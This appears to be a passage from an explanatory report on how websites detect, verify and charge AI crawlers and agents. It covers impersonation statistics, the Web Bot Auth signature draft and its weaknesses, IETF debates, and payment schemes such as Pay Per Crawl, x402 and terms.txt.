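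Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026), in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, tested how well such fingerprints work on AI agents. They built websites with different defences, sent six agents and some simpler bots to them, and analysed 1,383 visits. By combining evidence from the network, the request and the browser, they could tell all six agents from people and from one another. Address checks would not have been enough, because agents running on a user's own computer share that user's address.

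The study's human visits came from the researchers, using Chrome and Firefox on two laptops. This sample is too narrow to show how often the method would mistake real readers for bots, particularly readers who use an old phone, privacy software or a screen reader.

A site can also detect bots by their behaviour. *Protecting Small Organizations from AI Bots with Logrip* (2025) analyses the logs of the Community Science Institute, which publishes water-quality data in Ithaca, New York. The requests followed repetitive patterns over time, unlike human browsing, and the researchers estimated that AI bots and crawlers made 80 to 95 percent of them. Such patterns can justify blocking a bot, but they don't identify its owner, so a site can't use them to bill anyone. They are also little help in detecting an agent that opens a single page for one user.

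### How many bots give a false name

The best academic count of possibly false bot requests is in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (Kim, Bock and colleagues, 2025), which analysed 3.9 million page requests to 36 sites at one university over 40 days. If a single network sent more than 90 percent of the requests under a well-known bot's name, the paper treated requests under that name from other networks as possibly false. It found such requests under 18 names. They made up 33 of 9,103 requests (0.4 percent) for Googlebot and 381 of 15,132 (2.5 percent) for the Chinese search crawler Baiduspider.

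These rates are probably too low, because the university was already filtering out some impostors with lists of known addresses. The method also misses impostors on the same cloud as the real bot, and it can wrongly flag a bot that uses two clouds. For instance, it flagged ClaudeBot requests from Google's cloud, where TrustMyIP finds most of Anthropic's listed addresses.

Watanabe and Nakayashiki (2026), in *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?*, report more recent figures from glasp.co, a site of YouTube summaries run by the company they founded. For four weeks in October and November 2026, they recorded which requests Cloudflare had verified. They also checked whether the unverified requests came from networks that each bot's operator was known to use.

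| Name in the request | Not verified by Cloudflare | Not verified and from an unexpected network |
|---|---|---|
| Googlebot | 45.3% | 1.4% |
| GPTBot | 0.4% | 0.4% |
| ClaudeBot | 2.1% | 0.7% |
| ChatGPT-User | 50.6% | 1.0% |
| Claude-User | 99.8% | 13.1% |
| PerplexityBot | 91.6% | 5.4% |
| Perplexity-User | 100% | 99.1% |

An unverified request may still come from the real bot. Half of ChatGPT-User's requests were unverified, but those from its usual network matched the verified ones almost one to one. Likewise, 85.3 percent of unverified Googlebot requests from Google's network had a verified request for the same page within a minute. The researchers think most of these unverified requests were second log entries for the same fetch, though they don't know what caused them.

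The last column is a better guide to impersonation, but like the university study, it misses impostors on the expected cloud. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the Perplexity-User requests came from Perplexity's agents on other networks or from someone else using the name.

Vendors' estimates vary more. HUMAN Security's *AI Crawler Spoofing Exposed* (2025) finds that 5.7 percent of requests naming any of 16 AI crawlers were false, based on two weeks of traffic to its customers in July 2025. Nearly all the false requests, about two million a day, named ChatGPT-User, and they made up a sixth of all requests under that name. HUMAN sells bot blocking and works with TollBit, a firm that charges bots for access, so it gains if publishers worry about impostors.

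HUMAN says most of these requests came from the same Microsoft network as the real bot, but from addresses just outside OpenAI's published ranges. Its three example addresses all end in .0, which can also happen when software replaces the last number with 0 for privacy. If HUMAN's records had been altered this way, some genuine requests would have failed the check. But the suspect traffic stayed steady while verified traffic rose and fell, and if both were genuine, they would probably have moved together.

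DataDome's figures for February 2026 are much lower. PerplexityBot had the highest share of false requests, at nearly 2.4 percent, so ChatGPT-User's share must have been lower. Meta's training crawler, Meta-ExternalAgent, had the most false requests, at 16.4 million. DataDome does not explain how it decided which requests were false.

The two log studies suggest that at most 1 or 2 percent of requests made under the names Googlebot, GPTBot and ClaudeBot are impersonations, while estimates for ChatGPT-User range from about 1 to 16 percent. These figures exclude concealment. They also come mostly from sites where using a false name saved the bot no money, and impersonation could become more common if sites give some bots free access and charge others.

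### What a mistake costs a site that charges

If a newspaper charges AI crawlers $0.001 a page but admits Googlebot free, a scraper that calls itself Googlebot and takes 100,000 pages avoids a $100 bill. The newspaper may not have lost the full amount, because the scraper might have gone elsewhere rather than pay, but it has given away its articles. Checking the scraper's IP address would have shown that it wasn't Googlebot.

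A false name can also make the newspaper bill the wrong company. If it bills by User-Agent string and the scraper identifies itself as ClaudeBot, Anthropic receives a bill for pages it never fetched. At the rates in the log studies, the sum would be small, but Anthropic would have good reason to question the rest of the bill. The newspaper might also block ClaudeBot because of the scraper's bad behaviour and lose a buyer.

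When a site tries to detect bots that disguise themselves, it can block human readers by mistake. If it has a million human page views a month and wrongly blocks one in 200, it turns away 5,000 of them. Losing one subscriber who pays $10 a month costs the site as much each month as losing payment for 10,000 crawler fetches at $0.001 each. On glasp.co, a bot challenge stopped a large part of the requests that arrived through links from AI assistants. Watanabe and Nakayashiki do not give the number. Some of those visitors may have been bots, but others were probably human readers, and publishers already complain that AI companies no longer send them readers.

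Many sites that cannot tell useful bots from harmful ones block anything that looks automated. Marro, Chan and colleagues warn in *Permission Manifests for Web Agents* (2026) that this also shuts out accessibility tools and shopping assistants. A site that charges for crawling would also lose customers willing to pay for it.

If a site checks names strictly but does little to detect disguised bots, operators have a reason to disguise theirs. Chen and colleagues ran a test bot from a campus network, and 61 percent of the refusals it received under AI names disappeared when it identified itself as Chrome. About a tenth of sites still refused it because it wasn't running a full browser.

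## Verifying bots by signed requests

An operator can make its bot recognisable, whichever machine it runs on, by having it sign each request. Signing uses two linked keys, which are very long numbers. The operator keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. Software combines a text with the private key to produce a signature, a string that the bot sends with the text. Anyone with the public key can check that the holder of the private key signed that text, and the check fails if even one character has changed. The public key can't produce signatures, so a site can't use it to impersonate the bot, whereas it could with a shared secret.

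Web Bot Auth is a draft internet standard that applies this method to bots. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025, building on a general standard for signing web requests that the IETF published in February 2024. Meunier and Major, of Cloudflare and Google, wrote the current draft, dated September 2026. They designed it so that a site can verify a bot it has never dealt with.

### One signed request, field by field

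Suppose ExampleBot's operator owns the domain bot.example. The operator creates a key pair and puts the public key in a file called the key directory, at /.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory, a path the draft reserves for this purpose on every domain. In the draft's sample directory, there is one key, valid for 30 days, and sites may cache the file for a day.

When the bot asks news.example for an article, it adds three headers to the request: Signature-Agent, Signature-Input and Signature.

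| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Request line | `GET /flood-report` | The page the bot wants |
| Host | `news.example` | The site that should supply it |
| Signature-Agent | `bot.example` | The domain with the key directory (the header gives it as a full https address) |
| Signature-Input: signed parts | `@authority`, `signature-agent` | The signature covers the host name and the Signature-Agent value |
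| Signature-Input: created | `1796115600` | The time of signing, in seconds since the start of 1970: 09:00 UTC on 1 December 2026 |
| Signature-Input: expires | `1796115660` | One minute later |
| Signature-Input: keyid | `poqkLGiy…` | A fingerprint computed from the public key, which picks out the right key in the directory |
| Signature-Input: tag | `web-bot-auth` | The purpose of the signature, so that sites can ignore signatures made for something else |
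| Signature | `RdNFx5Bj…` | The signature itself |

The bot's software creates the signature by using its private key to sign a text containing the host name, the Signature-Agent value and the settings in Signature-Input. Extending the expiry time or substituting another domain then invalidates the signature. The User-Agent string is signed only if the bot adds it to that text, so a site that bills by signature should bill the domain in Signature-Agent rather than the name in the User-Agent string.

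The site, or the CDN in front of it, then checks the request:

1. It reads the three headers. If it can't make sense of them, it may reply with a 400 code, meaning a faulty request.
2. It looks at the tag and may discard a signature made for another purpose.
3. It looks for a key with the right fingerprint among those it already has from bot.example. If it has none, it can download the directory, with limits on size and time, because any stranger can name an address for it to open.
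4. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received, tests the signature against the public key and checks that the signature has not expired.

The check can succeed, fail or remain undecided, which can happen if the bot's directory is offline. Meunier and Major advise sites to treat an undecided request as neither genuine nor false and to use their other checks instead.

A site that stores keys by fingerprint alone in step 3 can bill the wrong company. For example, a scraper could publish a key on its own domain and visit once under its own name, so that the site stores the key. The scraper could then sign a request that names OpenAI's domain in Signature-Agent. The site would find the stored key, accept the signature and bill OpenAI. OpenAI could neither notice nor prevent this, because the site never opened OpenAI's directory. The draft therefore requires sites to look up each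 key together with the address that published it.

According to the IETF (2025) minutes of the working group's meeting in Montréal, Jonathan Hoyland raised the related risk that anyone can post a copy of another bot's public key on their own domain. The copy doesn't let them sign anything, and they can't use it to claim the bot's requests because the current draft requires every bot to sign its own key address.

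### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that the covered parts of the message were signed with the private key that matches a public key published at the given address. It doesn't prove who runs the bot, whether the bot is honest, what the operator will do with the page, or whether the site should let the bot in.

Anyone can register a domain with "openai" in its name, post a key there and send valid signatures, so a site needs another way to find out which domain belongs to OpenAI. Google has published the address its agent signs under, agent.bot.goog. Meta began signing some requests in October 2026 without an announcement. Rijo (2026) reports in *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* that Meta's crawler documentation still mentioned neither signatures nor a key directory at the end of that month. A site could check the signature but had to decide for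 itself whether the signing domain was Meta's.

Reyzelman (2026), in *Intent, Not Identity*, argues that knowing a bot's identity isn't enough to decide whether to grant it access. A site may also want to know why the bot is requesting the content, but the working group's charter excludes any vocabulary for a bot's intentions.

The signature also identifies a service, not the person using it. If one customer of a shopping agent abuses a site, the site may have to block the agent for everyone. Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026) describes this problem. Rijo's *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* (2026) reports a partial remedy called a Hashed User ID, a scrambled account identifier that lets a site act against one account behind a shared agent. A coalition whose members Rijo could not name plans to bring the question of agent identity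 to the IETF.

### Copied signatures

ExampleBot signed the host name but not the article's path. Until the signature expires, anyone who obtains a copy can use it to request any other page on news.example and pass the check. Encryption hides the headers in transit, so obtaining a copy would require access to a place where the request is readable, such as a proxy or a poorly secured log.

If the newspaper bills ExampleBot's operator for every request signed by bot.example, the operator also pays for pages fetched by anyone who copies a signature. At ten pages a second and $0.001 a page, a copied signature that is valid for one minute could cost the operator $0.60. The sample request in the draft is valid for 11,111 seconds, about three hours, which would allow $111 of fetching. Meunier and Major recommend a maximum of 24 hours, which would allow $864. According to Rijo's *Explaining Web Bot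 Auth* (2026), Cloudflare advises about a minute because it doesn't check whether a signature has been used before.

A bot can also sign the path, so that a copied signature fetches only that page. The draft recommends this for operators who want narrower signatures but doesn't require it. Signing each path uses some extra bandwidth, because the bot can no longer send one signature and refer back to it for the rest of the connection. A publisher that bills by signature could reasonably require signed paths in its contracts, since the extra bandwidth costs far less than a disputed invoice.

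Someone who copies a signed request can replay it for the same page, even if the signature covers the path. To prevent this, the bot can include a nonce, a random value that it uses once, and the site can refuse any nonce it has already seen. This is easy on one server, but a CDN with servers around the world would have to record every nonce in a shared list before answering. Otherwise, someone could use a copied nonce on two servers at once.

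Patton (2025), of Cloudflare, told the IETF's HTTP group that he and Hoyland feared the signatures might not be secure enough for this use. They proposed tying each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it, so that a copy would fail on any other connection. But a CDN opens its own connection to the origin, so the origin couldn't check the bot's signature itself and would have to rely on the CDN's check. Web Bot Auth puts the signature in the request partly so that it can pass through intermediaries like CDNs.

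### Stolen keys and discarded domains

An operator should replace its keys regularly. It adds the new key to the directory and removes the old one once that key expires. Sites that recognised bot.example before the change still recognise it, because they identify the bot by its key address and not by the key.

If someone steals a private key, the operator can remove the matching public key from the directory but has no way to notify sites of the removal. A site that downloaded the sample directory just before the theft could accept the thief's signatures for another day. Taking the whole directory offline would make matters worse, because sites must keep their stored keys when a download fails so that an ordinary outage doesn't cut off a legitimate bot everywhere.

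Meunier and Major suggest short-lived signatures as the only faster defence. These limit the damage from a copied signature, but someone who has stolen the key can keep making new ones. An operator that risks a large bill should therefore let sites store its directory for only, say, an hour and accept the extra downloads.

A bot can also abandon its domain and start again with another. The draft isn't designed to prevent this, since its purpose is to help honest bots that want recognition. A signature therefore does little to help a site collect a debt, because a scraper that doesn't pay its bill can return the next day under a new domain with a clean record. A site can give credit to bots it has known for months and ask strangers to pay in advance, but honest newcomers then have to pay in advance too.

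### Requests without a signature

Most requests carry no signature, and Meunier and Major warn sites not to conclude anything about the sender from that. The sender may be a person, an honest bot that doesn't sign, or a bot that is hiding its identity.

Signatures can therefore stop a scraper from impersonating another bot, but not from hiding that it is a bot. Without the private key, a scraper cannot sign as bot.example, but it can still omit all three headers, identify itself as Chrome and read the articles for free.

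Signatures stop impersonation completely only when the real bot signs all its requests. Google signs only some of the requests from Google-Agent, which browses on users' behalf, so an unsigned request under that name may be genuine. An impostor can therefore omit the signature, and the site has to go back to checking the IP address. Once an operator promises to sign every request, a site can refuse any unsigned request that uses the bot's name.

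Signing also lets previously anonymous bots identify themselves. Muse, Meta's personal agent, browsed and shopped from cloud servers without identifying itself until Meta began signing some of its requests. Other operators may see little reason to sign their requests if bots that pass for browsers can still read pages without paying.

### Agent cards and registries

A key directory contains keys and little else. Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026), in *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, propose a companion file in which an operator describes its bot. ExampleBot's card could give:

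- its name, a contact address and a page about the bot;
- the User-Agent string it sends and the name it looks for in robots.txt;
- whether it crawls on its own or fetches pages when a user asks;
- the purpose of its fetches, such as text and data mining;
- how many requests a second a site should expect;
- where to find its list of IP addresses.

Such a card would link the web address in a bot's signature to the bot name used in robots.txt, so a site could tell which rules apply to that bot. It would also give publishers a contact for unpaid bills.

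However, the operator fills in its own card, and could claim another bot's User-Agent string or misstate its bot's purpose. Almost every entry is optional. The June 2026 draft still lacks a format for telling a bot to slow down, and its privacy section is mostly a placeholder.

A registry in this proposal is a list of links to cards. Anyone can publish one, even as a file in a public code repository, and a site can choose which lists to use. A list helps with the lookalike domains described above if its compiler has checked who owns each domain. The draft doesn't require that check, so the reliability of a listing depends on who compiled the list.

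### Who signs and who checks

Several large companies sign requests from their agents, but often only some of them.

| Company | What it signs | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Google-Agent | A subset of requests, as an experiment |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT agent | Signs its outgoing requests |
| Amazon | Browsers run through Bedrock AgentCore, its service for hosting agents | One key for the whole service, with separate keys for customers planned |
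| Meta | Muse and the search crawler Meta-WebIndexer | A small number of requests since about 12 October 2026 |

None of these is a training crawler, so a publisher that wants to charge GPTBot or ClaudeBot still has to rely mainly on address lists.

Amazon's single key also recreates the problem of shared IP addresses, since a site can't use it to block one customer's bot and admit another's.

Cloudflare has accepted signatures to verify bots since July 2025. Operators must register their key directories before Cloudflare counts their traffic as verified, although the draft doesn't require any prior arrangement. Rijo reports that the web host Vercel, the shop platform Shopify and the login company Stytch have added support. Google still advises sites to use IP addresses and reverse DNS by default and to treat signatures as a supplement.

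There are no public figures for the share of bot traffic that is signed. The closest evidence comes from Jérôme Segura of DataDome, who noticed Meta's signatures. He wrote in late October that DataDome saw only a "relatively small number" of signed requests from Meta, as Rijo reports, and that sites still needed browser fingerprinting to recognise the rest. Segura gave no count or percentage, and DataDome sells that kind of detection. But Google signs only some of its requests, and this and its advice to sites also suggest that signatures cover a small part of bot traffic.

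### A standard behind schedule

According to its charter page, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, the IETF group planned by April 2026 to send its specifications for authenticating and describing bots to the IETF's steering group, which decides whether a document becomes a standard. A guide to running the system was due in August.

The group missed the April date. It adopted Meunier and Major's draft only on 1 September and had not sent it to the steering group by then. As of June, the group had not adopted the draft on agent cards. Disagreement about the purpose of the work probably explains much of the delay. The agenda for an interim meeting set aside 50 minutes for use cases before any discussion of rival designs (IETF, 2026).

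Companies began signing requests long before the specification was stable, and some bots still send Signature-Agent in an older format. A site that checks signatures with its own software may have to accept both formats for some time.

### Should bots have to identify themselves?

When the IETF considered forming the group in July 2025, 120 participants agreed that the IETF was the right place for the work and one disagreed, according to the IETF (2025) minutes. Sites and bot operators both spoke in favour. Chris Needham of the BBC said that bots made 23 percent of the requests to bbc.com, even with some blocked through robots.txt, and took between 10 and 100 million pages a day. He said the BBC wanted to hold licensees to their contracts but struggled to keep track of bots whose names and addresses changed. Casey Gowrie said that Vercel checked more than 100 bots by several methods, work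 that smaller companies might not be able to afford. Google wanted to stop other bots from damaging its crawler's reputation, and OpenAI wanted sites to be able to let its bots in.

Small operators could benefit more than large ones. Nottingham argues that tying reputation to something other than an IP address would make competition more equal between bots on rented machines and bots whose operators own their addresses. The start-up that a newspaper blocked for a previous tenant's behaviour could identify itself by signature, provided the newspaper checked signatures before blocking addresses. But it would still start with no reputation. Large, well-behaved bots need signatures less. In *Web Bot Auth*, a message to the group's mailing list, Lindahl (2025) pointed out that many of them already have address lists that sites can easily get. Lindahl works for Common Crawl, which publishes an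 open archive of the web.

By the Montréal meeting in November 2025, opposition had grown. Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell pressed the group to define the problem before choosing a solution, and the chairs dropped the planned presentations of detailed proposals. Rescorla wanted to protect anonymous browsing and to deal with excessive bot traffic without singling out particular bots. Alissa Cooper doubted that a bot's identity was a good guide to its behaviour.

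Daniel Gillmor gave the example of Consumer Reports, the US product-testing organisation, which might send a bot to find out what prices a shop shows an anonymous visitor. If the bot had to identify itself, the shop could refuse it or show it different prices. Samuel Schlesinger agreed that letting a site block Consumer Reports would be a bad outcome. A publisher that charges for access has the same power over a journalist investigating it.

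Gillmor also expected sites and hidden bots to keep trying to outwit each other whatever the group did, so he argued that the main effect of Web Bot Auth would be a fast lane for well-resourced companies. Cooper worried about well-meaning independent operators with little money, and Kevin O'Connor expected the overall effect on the web to be negative. Meunier replied that the group also wanted bots to have fair access. Nottingham, who had made the original case for the work, acknowledged that reputations build up over time and could concentrate the market in established bots. At the end, David Schinazi, one of the chairs, conceded that many people in the room disagreed with the charter.

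The critics mainly fear that sites will come to require signatures from every bot. The draft doesn't require this, but sites can. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing for public services and established businesses, already recommends "No signature, no entry" when an agent asks to do something consequential. This advice concerns transactions, where a false identity can do more harm than on a news page. A publisher could apply the same rule to bots that only read its pages, but only if it can recognise them as bots.

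EFF, the US digital-rights group, supports protecting sites from bots that overload them but objects to using signatures to charge for access. It warns that sites could admit only a preapproved list of signed bots and demand licence payments from everyone else, which would shut out researchers, archivists and start-ups that cannot pay. A publisher could partly meet this objection by giving these groups free access, but they would still have to ask each publisher for it.

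Nottingham describes disagreement about who would gain power. Some people think AI bots justify giving sites more control, while others worry about the effect on readers who use accessibility tools or agents. Some see bots as a check on powerful sites, though he notes that some bots can also have disproportionate power over sites. He considers limiting excessive traffic and auditing bots' behaviour much less controversial than controlling access, which in his view includes charging for it.

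He also observes that making access conditional on payment doesn't necessarily require a real-world identity. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a system that could work this way. A bot registers with an organisation called an anchor, which checks that it meets some condition, such as belonging to a registered company or having paid $100. The anchor gives the bot a signed endorsement. At each new site, the bot presents a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that it holds a valid endorsement without revealing which one. The site then issues a credential good for a limited number of requests. The site can see which anchor endorsed the bot, but can't tell that anchor's bots apart or link one bot's visits to each other.

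A publisher could use this system to admit any bot that had paid, but not to give one AI company a contract price, refuse another or audit what each had fetched. Rescorla and Barnes accept these restrictions because they want to make it hard for sites to discriminate against individual bots. They also acknowledge that a bot could exceed its limits by collecting several credentials if registration were cheap, and that the design has had little security analysis. Anchors could also become gatekeepers, since the system is easiest for bots to use if there are only a few anchors.

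The group's July 2026 agenda (IETF, 2026) gave signatures and anonymous credentials 40 minutes each. The two sides overlap, since Meunier and Schlesinger co-wrote the architecture that Rescorla and Barnes build on.

Mozilla's *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* describes a similar system for human readers, which Mozilla is designing with other browser makers and Cloudflare. A VPN company, which hides its customers' IP addresses, could vouch for each subscriber, and a site could then limit each subscriber's requests without learning who they are. If this works, sites will be able to restrict heavy unsigned traffic without making readers log in.

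## Collecting payment with HTTP 402

Once a site has identified a bot, it can quote a price. The 402 response code means that payment is due, but the code alone doesn't specify the amount, currency or payee. *Launching the x402 Foundation with Coinbase, and support for x402 transactions* (Allen, Whiteside and colleagues, September 2025) reports that sites on Cloudflare's network sent more than a billion 402 responses a day. It suggests that bots often ignored them partly because nobody had agreed on a format for the price.

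The two main formats are now Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl and x402. In Pay Per Crawl, the bot proves who operates it and gets the page, and Cloudflare bills the operator afterwards. In x402, the bot pays before it gets the page and can stay anonymous. A bot built for one format can't pay in the other, so an operator that wants to buy from both kinds of site has to support both.

### Pay Per Crawl: the page first, the bill later

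To buy pages, a crawler's operator first registers with Cloudflare, supplying the address of its key directory and its bot's User-Agent string. The operator also adds payment details to a Cloudflare account and sets the bot to sign every request. According to Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025), the site sets one price for its whole domain and chooses whether to give each crawler free access, charge it or block it.

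Suppose news.example charges one cent a page. ExampleBot requests the flood report with its signature headers but makes no offer to pay. Cloudflare replies:

```
HTTP 402 Payment Required
crawler-price: USD 0.01
```

The bot accepts by repeating the signed request with one more header:

```
GET /flood-report
crawler-exact-price: USD 0.01
```

Cloudflare checks the request, serves the article and confirms the charge:

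```
HTTP 200 OK
crawler-charged: USD 0.01
```

A bot can skip the first exchange by putting the most it will pay in a `crawler-max-price` header. If ExampleBot offers up to five cents, it gets the article at once, and Cloudflare charges it only the site's price of one cent. If it offers up to half a cent, it gets a 402 with the price. The bot's operator loses nothing by stating its true limit, as long as nobody uses those limits to set later prices.

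Cloudflare adds up each operator's purchases. Allen and colleagues say that operators in the trial pay once at the end of each day, by credit card or bank account. An operator that buys 100,000 pages in a day at one cent each therefore pays a single charge of $1,000.

A site owner can also choose to charge a crawler whose operator has no account with Cloudflare. The crawler can't pay, so it gets no page, but the 402 response at least shows the operator that access is for sale. Cloudflare applies a site's firewall and bot-blocking rules before its prices, so an owner who forgets to remove an old block on AI bots will turn away crawlers that would have paid, without quoting them a price.

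In Cloudflare's launch example, the signature covers the host name and the key address but not the price header. The signature therefore proves whose bot sent the request, but not that the operator promised to pay. If the operator disputes the bill, Cloudflare can produce its log but no signed promise to pay. Cloudflare also returns a 402 for any fault in a paid request, so an operator whose signature has expired gets the same code as one whose offer was too low.

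### x402: payment before the page

Coinbase, a US cryptocurrency company, designed x402 for buyers who have no account with the seller. Buyers mostly pay in stablecoins, which are digital tokens meant to hold the value of a currency. They usually use USDC, a token that represents one US dollar. A private key controls the wallet that holds the buyer's tokens, and a public ledger called a blockchain records each transfer. Blanco (2026) notes in *Cobrar a la IA por contenido* that the Linux Foundation has hosted the protocol since July 2026, with 40 members including Visa, Mastercard and Google.

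Amazon's cloud company, Amazon Web Services, added x402 to its web firewall in June 2026. When ExampleBot requests an article without paying, the firewall sends a 402 response with these terms, which AWS's *How AI traffic monetization works* lists:

| Term | Example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 0.01 USDC | The charge for this request |
| Network | Base or Solana | The blockchains on which the site accepts payment |
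| `payTo` | The newspaper's wallet address | Where the money goes |
| Maximum timeout | 60 seconds | The time limit for the payment |
| Scheme | Exact amount | How to work out the charge |

The purchase then takes five steps:

1. The bot signs an authorisation to transfer one cent and repeats its request with the authorisation in a `payment-signature` header.
2. AWS checks that the authorisation is valid and that the wallet holds enough money, using a Coinbase service called a facilitator. If the check fails, AWS sends another 402.
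3. AWS fetches the article from the origin but does not yet release it.
4. The facilitator makes the transfer on the blockchain.
5. AWS sends the article, with confirmation of the payment in a `payment-response` header.

Cloudflare's Monetization Gateway works in the same order, according to VAR/LOG/CZ's *Cloudflare Monetization Gateway* (2026). Cloudflare checks the payment, then passes the request to the origin with a signed token in a `PAYMENT-CONTEXT` header. It strongly recommends that the origin check this token before serving paid content, because a scraper that discovered the origin's address could otherwise bypass Cloudflare and read the articles for free.

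The gateway allows fixed prices from $0.001 to $100 a request, and variable prices for jobs whose cost the seller can't know in advance. For variable prices, the buyer authorises a maximum, and the seller's server reports the amount used when the job is done. Only the seller counts the usage, so the maximum is the buyer's main protection against overcharging.

AWS warns that payment adds several seconds to a request, while Lohe and colleagues are aiming for less than one second on Cloudflare. If each payment takes three seconds, an agent that reads ten pages one after another keeps its user waiting an extra 30 seconds. A crawler can pay for many pages in parallel, but 100,000 pages still require 100,000 transfers.

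The Machine Payments Protocol, a newer alternative, is meant to reduce this overhead. According to Cloudflare, it adds sessions for pay-as-you-go use and accepts stablecoins, as well as cards through the payments company Stripe. Its clients can also buy from existing x402 sellers.

### Failed fetches, retries and reused payments

| What goes wrong | Pay Per Crawl | x402 on AWS |
|---|---|---|
| The site returns an error | Cloudflare records no charge | AWS does not settle the payment |
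| The payment fails | The operator already has the page, and Cloudflare has to pursue the bill | AWS withholds the page and sends a 402 |
| The connection drops and the bot tries again | The second successful fetch is a second charge | The bot can retry free for 15 minutes if it labelled its payment |
| Someone reuses a payment proof | A copied signature can work until it expires | AWS rejects it, because each authorisation works once |

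Both systems use the HTTP status code to determine whether the site delivered the content. Cloudflare bills only for codes in the 200s, so a bot's operator is charged for a notice that an article has gone if the server sends it with a 200 code. The rule can also favour the buyer. A bot that already has a copy of a page can check whether it has changed, and if it hasn't, the server normally replies with a 304, which is free under Cloudflare's rule.

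Retries on AWS depend on an optional x402 extension called a payment identifier. The bot attaches a label to its payment, and if the article never arrives, it resends the request with the same label. AWS recognises the earlier payment and doesn't charge again. A bot that omits the label and resends its old authorisation gets a new 402, so it has to pay twice for one article. AWS records the label and the payer's wallet address in the seller's log, which helps a site answer a complaint about a double charge.

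AWS checks the buyer's funds before it fetches the page and collects payment afterwards. A buyer that emptied its wallet in between would get nothing, but the origin would have done the work without being paid. This hardly matters for a news article, but it could be expensive for a site that sells long computations.

### Does the site need to know who is paying?

A site can collect payment without knowing who is paying. In x402, Lohe and colleagues write, "the payment itself is the credential". If every request costs a cent, a scraper gains nothing by calling itself GPTBot, because the real GPTBot pays the same price. The start-up whose rented address had a bad history could buy articles on its first visit, as long as the newspaper quoted a price before blocking the address. A journalist's bot could buy pages without revealing who sent it.

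Letting customers pay without an account may also bring in more of them. API2PDF, which converts web pages and documents to PDF files, used to require registration and, after a month, a payment card. According to VAR/LOG/CZ, Cloudflare says these requirements drove away more than half of prospective customers. API2PDF now answers a request from someone without an account with a 402 and an offer to pay immediately. The number of people who have accepted that offer would be better evidence of whether this brings in customers.

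Most publishers want people to read without paying through x402, so they have to distinguish people from bots. AWS documents a rule that charges only for requests its software has labelled as coming from bots. AWS's *Pricing configuration* describes these labels as probabilistic and recommends trying the rules in a test mode before charging real money.

Cloudflare's gateway lets a seller charge either everyone or only verified bots. Charging everyone would also send human readers a 402 response. Charging only verified bots lets unverified ones in free, which gives operators a reason not to verify theirs. A site that chooses this setting needs a separate rule to block unverified bots.

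A site that charges different prices also needs to identify bots, but only those that want the lower price. AWS counts a bot as verified if it has a valid signature or comes from a documented address range under a known name. It counts a bot as unverified if it recognises the bot only by signs such as its name or behaviour. A site can charge verified search crawlers one cent and all other bots three cents. A bot that hides its name then pays the higher price without the site having to identify it. A surcharge on one named company is much harder to enforce, because that company's bot can drop its name and pay the standard price.

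A wallet address can identify a buyer to a limited extent. The seller sees the same address each time a bot pays from the same wallet, so it could offer a discount after 10,000 purchases. But it couldn't ban a buyer by blocking the address, because the buyer can open another wallet in minutes.

Enforcing a licence requires identifying the buyer. The 402 response from AWS can include licence terms as well as a price, according to Stripe. Suppose a newspaper sells an article under terms that forbid training and later finds that a model was trained on it. The newspaper can show which wallet paid, but it still has to find the company that owns the wallet. A signature narrows the search to a domain. Pay Per Crawl goes further because every buyer has given Cloudflare its payment details, but the newspaper doesn't have them.

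Billing afterwards requires identifying the bot so that the bill reaches the right party. It also makes less payment information public than x402 does. An x402 site shows its wallet address to any bot that asks for a price, and anyone can look up transfers to that address on the blockchain. A rival could therefore add up the site's sales and, if a buyer always uses one wallet, see which sites that buyer pays.

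### Promising now and settling later

Allen and colleagues proposed a third arrangement in September 2025, a deferred-payment scheme for x402. The bot signs a promise to pay, gets the page, and settles later. They wanted to allow time for disputes and to let operators record one total instead of thousands of tiny payments.

The site's 402 response contains an offer. For the flood report, its main fields would be:

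```
scheme:   deferred
resource: https://news.example/flood-report
id:       abc123
termsUrl: https://news.example/terms
```

The bot accepts by sending the request again with a promise and a signature that covers it:

```
Payment: scheme="deferred", id="abc123"
Signature-Agent: bot.example
Signature-Input: sig=("payment" "signature-agent")
```

The site checks the signature against the operator's public key, sends the page and repeats the offer's number in a `Payment-Response` header. No blockchain transfer takes place at this point. At the end of the day or month, the site uses the numbers to draw up a bill, which the operator can pay by card, bank transfer or stablecoin. The two sides can also count the fetches against a subscription or an existing licence.

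This scheme fixes one weakness of Pay Per Crawl's launch example by including the promise to pay in the signature. It also links each purchase to a page of terms. But the bot signs only the offer's number, not the price or terms, so the site should keep a copy of both as they stood on the day of the purchase. The site should also accept each number only once, because the example's signature covers neither the host nor the path and stays valid for about three hours.

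The drawback is that the site again has to trust the buyer, so it may prefer ordinary x402 for buyers it doesn't know. Cloudflare said it would bring the scheme to Pay Per Crawl, and WotWP's *Can you charge AI bots for reading your site?* (2026) still described this as a plan in December 2026.

### terms.txt: charging from the site's own server

Chowdhury objects that a site can enforce a price today only by sending its traffic through a particular company's proxy. In September 2026 Chowdhury proposed terms.txt, with which a site's own server could state its terms, check signatures and payments, and issue receipts. The site would publish its terms in a file like this one:

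```
Terms-Id: 2026-12-01
Payment: voucher https://settle.example/

Path: /news/
Unsigned: allow
Purpose: search allow use=reference
Purpose: train-ai charge 0.01 USD/request

Path: /archive/
Unsigned: challenge
Purpose: research allow use=full
Purpose: agent charge 0.02 USD/request delegation=read:archive
Purpose: train-ai deny
```

Each block gives the rules for one part of the site. In the news section, search crawlers read for free and training crawlers pay a cent. In the archive, researchers read for free, training crawlers are blocked, and an agent must pay two cents and show that a reader has given it permission. The reader's login service issues that permission under a pseudonym, so the newspaper learns that a subscriber sent the agent but not which subscriber.

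The news section also accepts unsigned requests, because ordinary browsers don't sign theirs, so a training crawler can avoid the charge by leaving out its signature. Chowdhury's sample file has the same gap, and according to the paper, the system can't stop unauthenticated scraping. The archive closes the gap by refusing unsigned requests, but the newspaper then needs another way to let human subscribers in.

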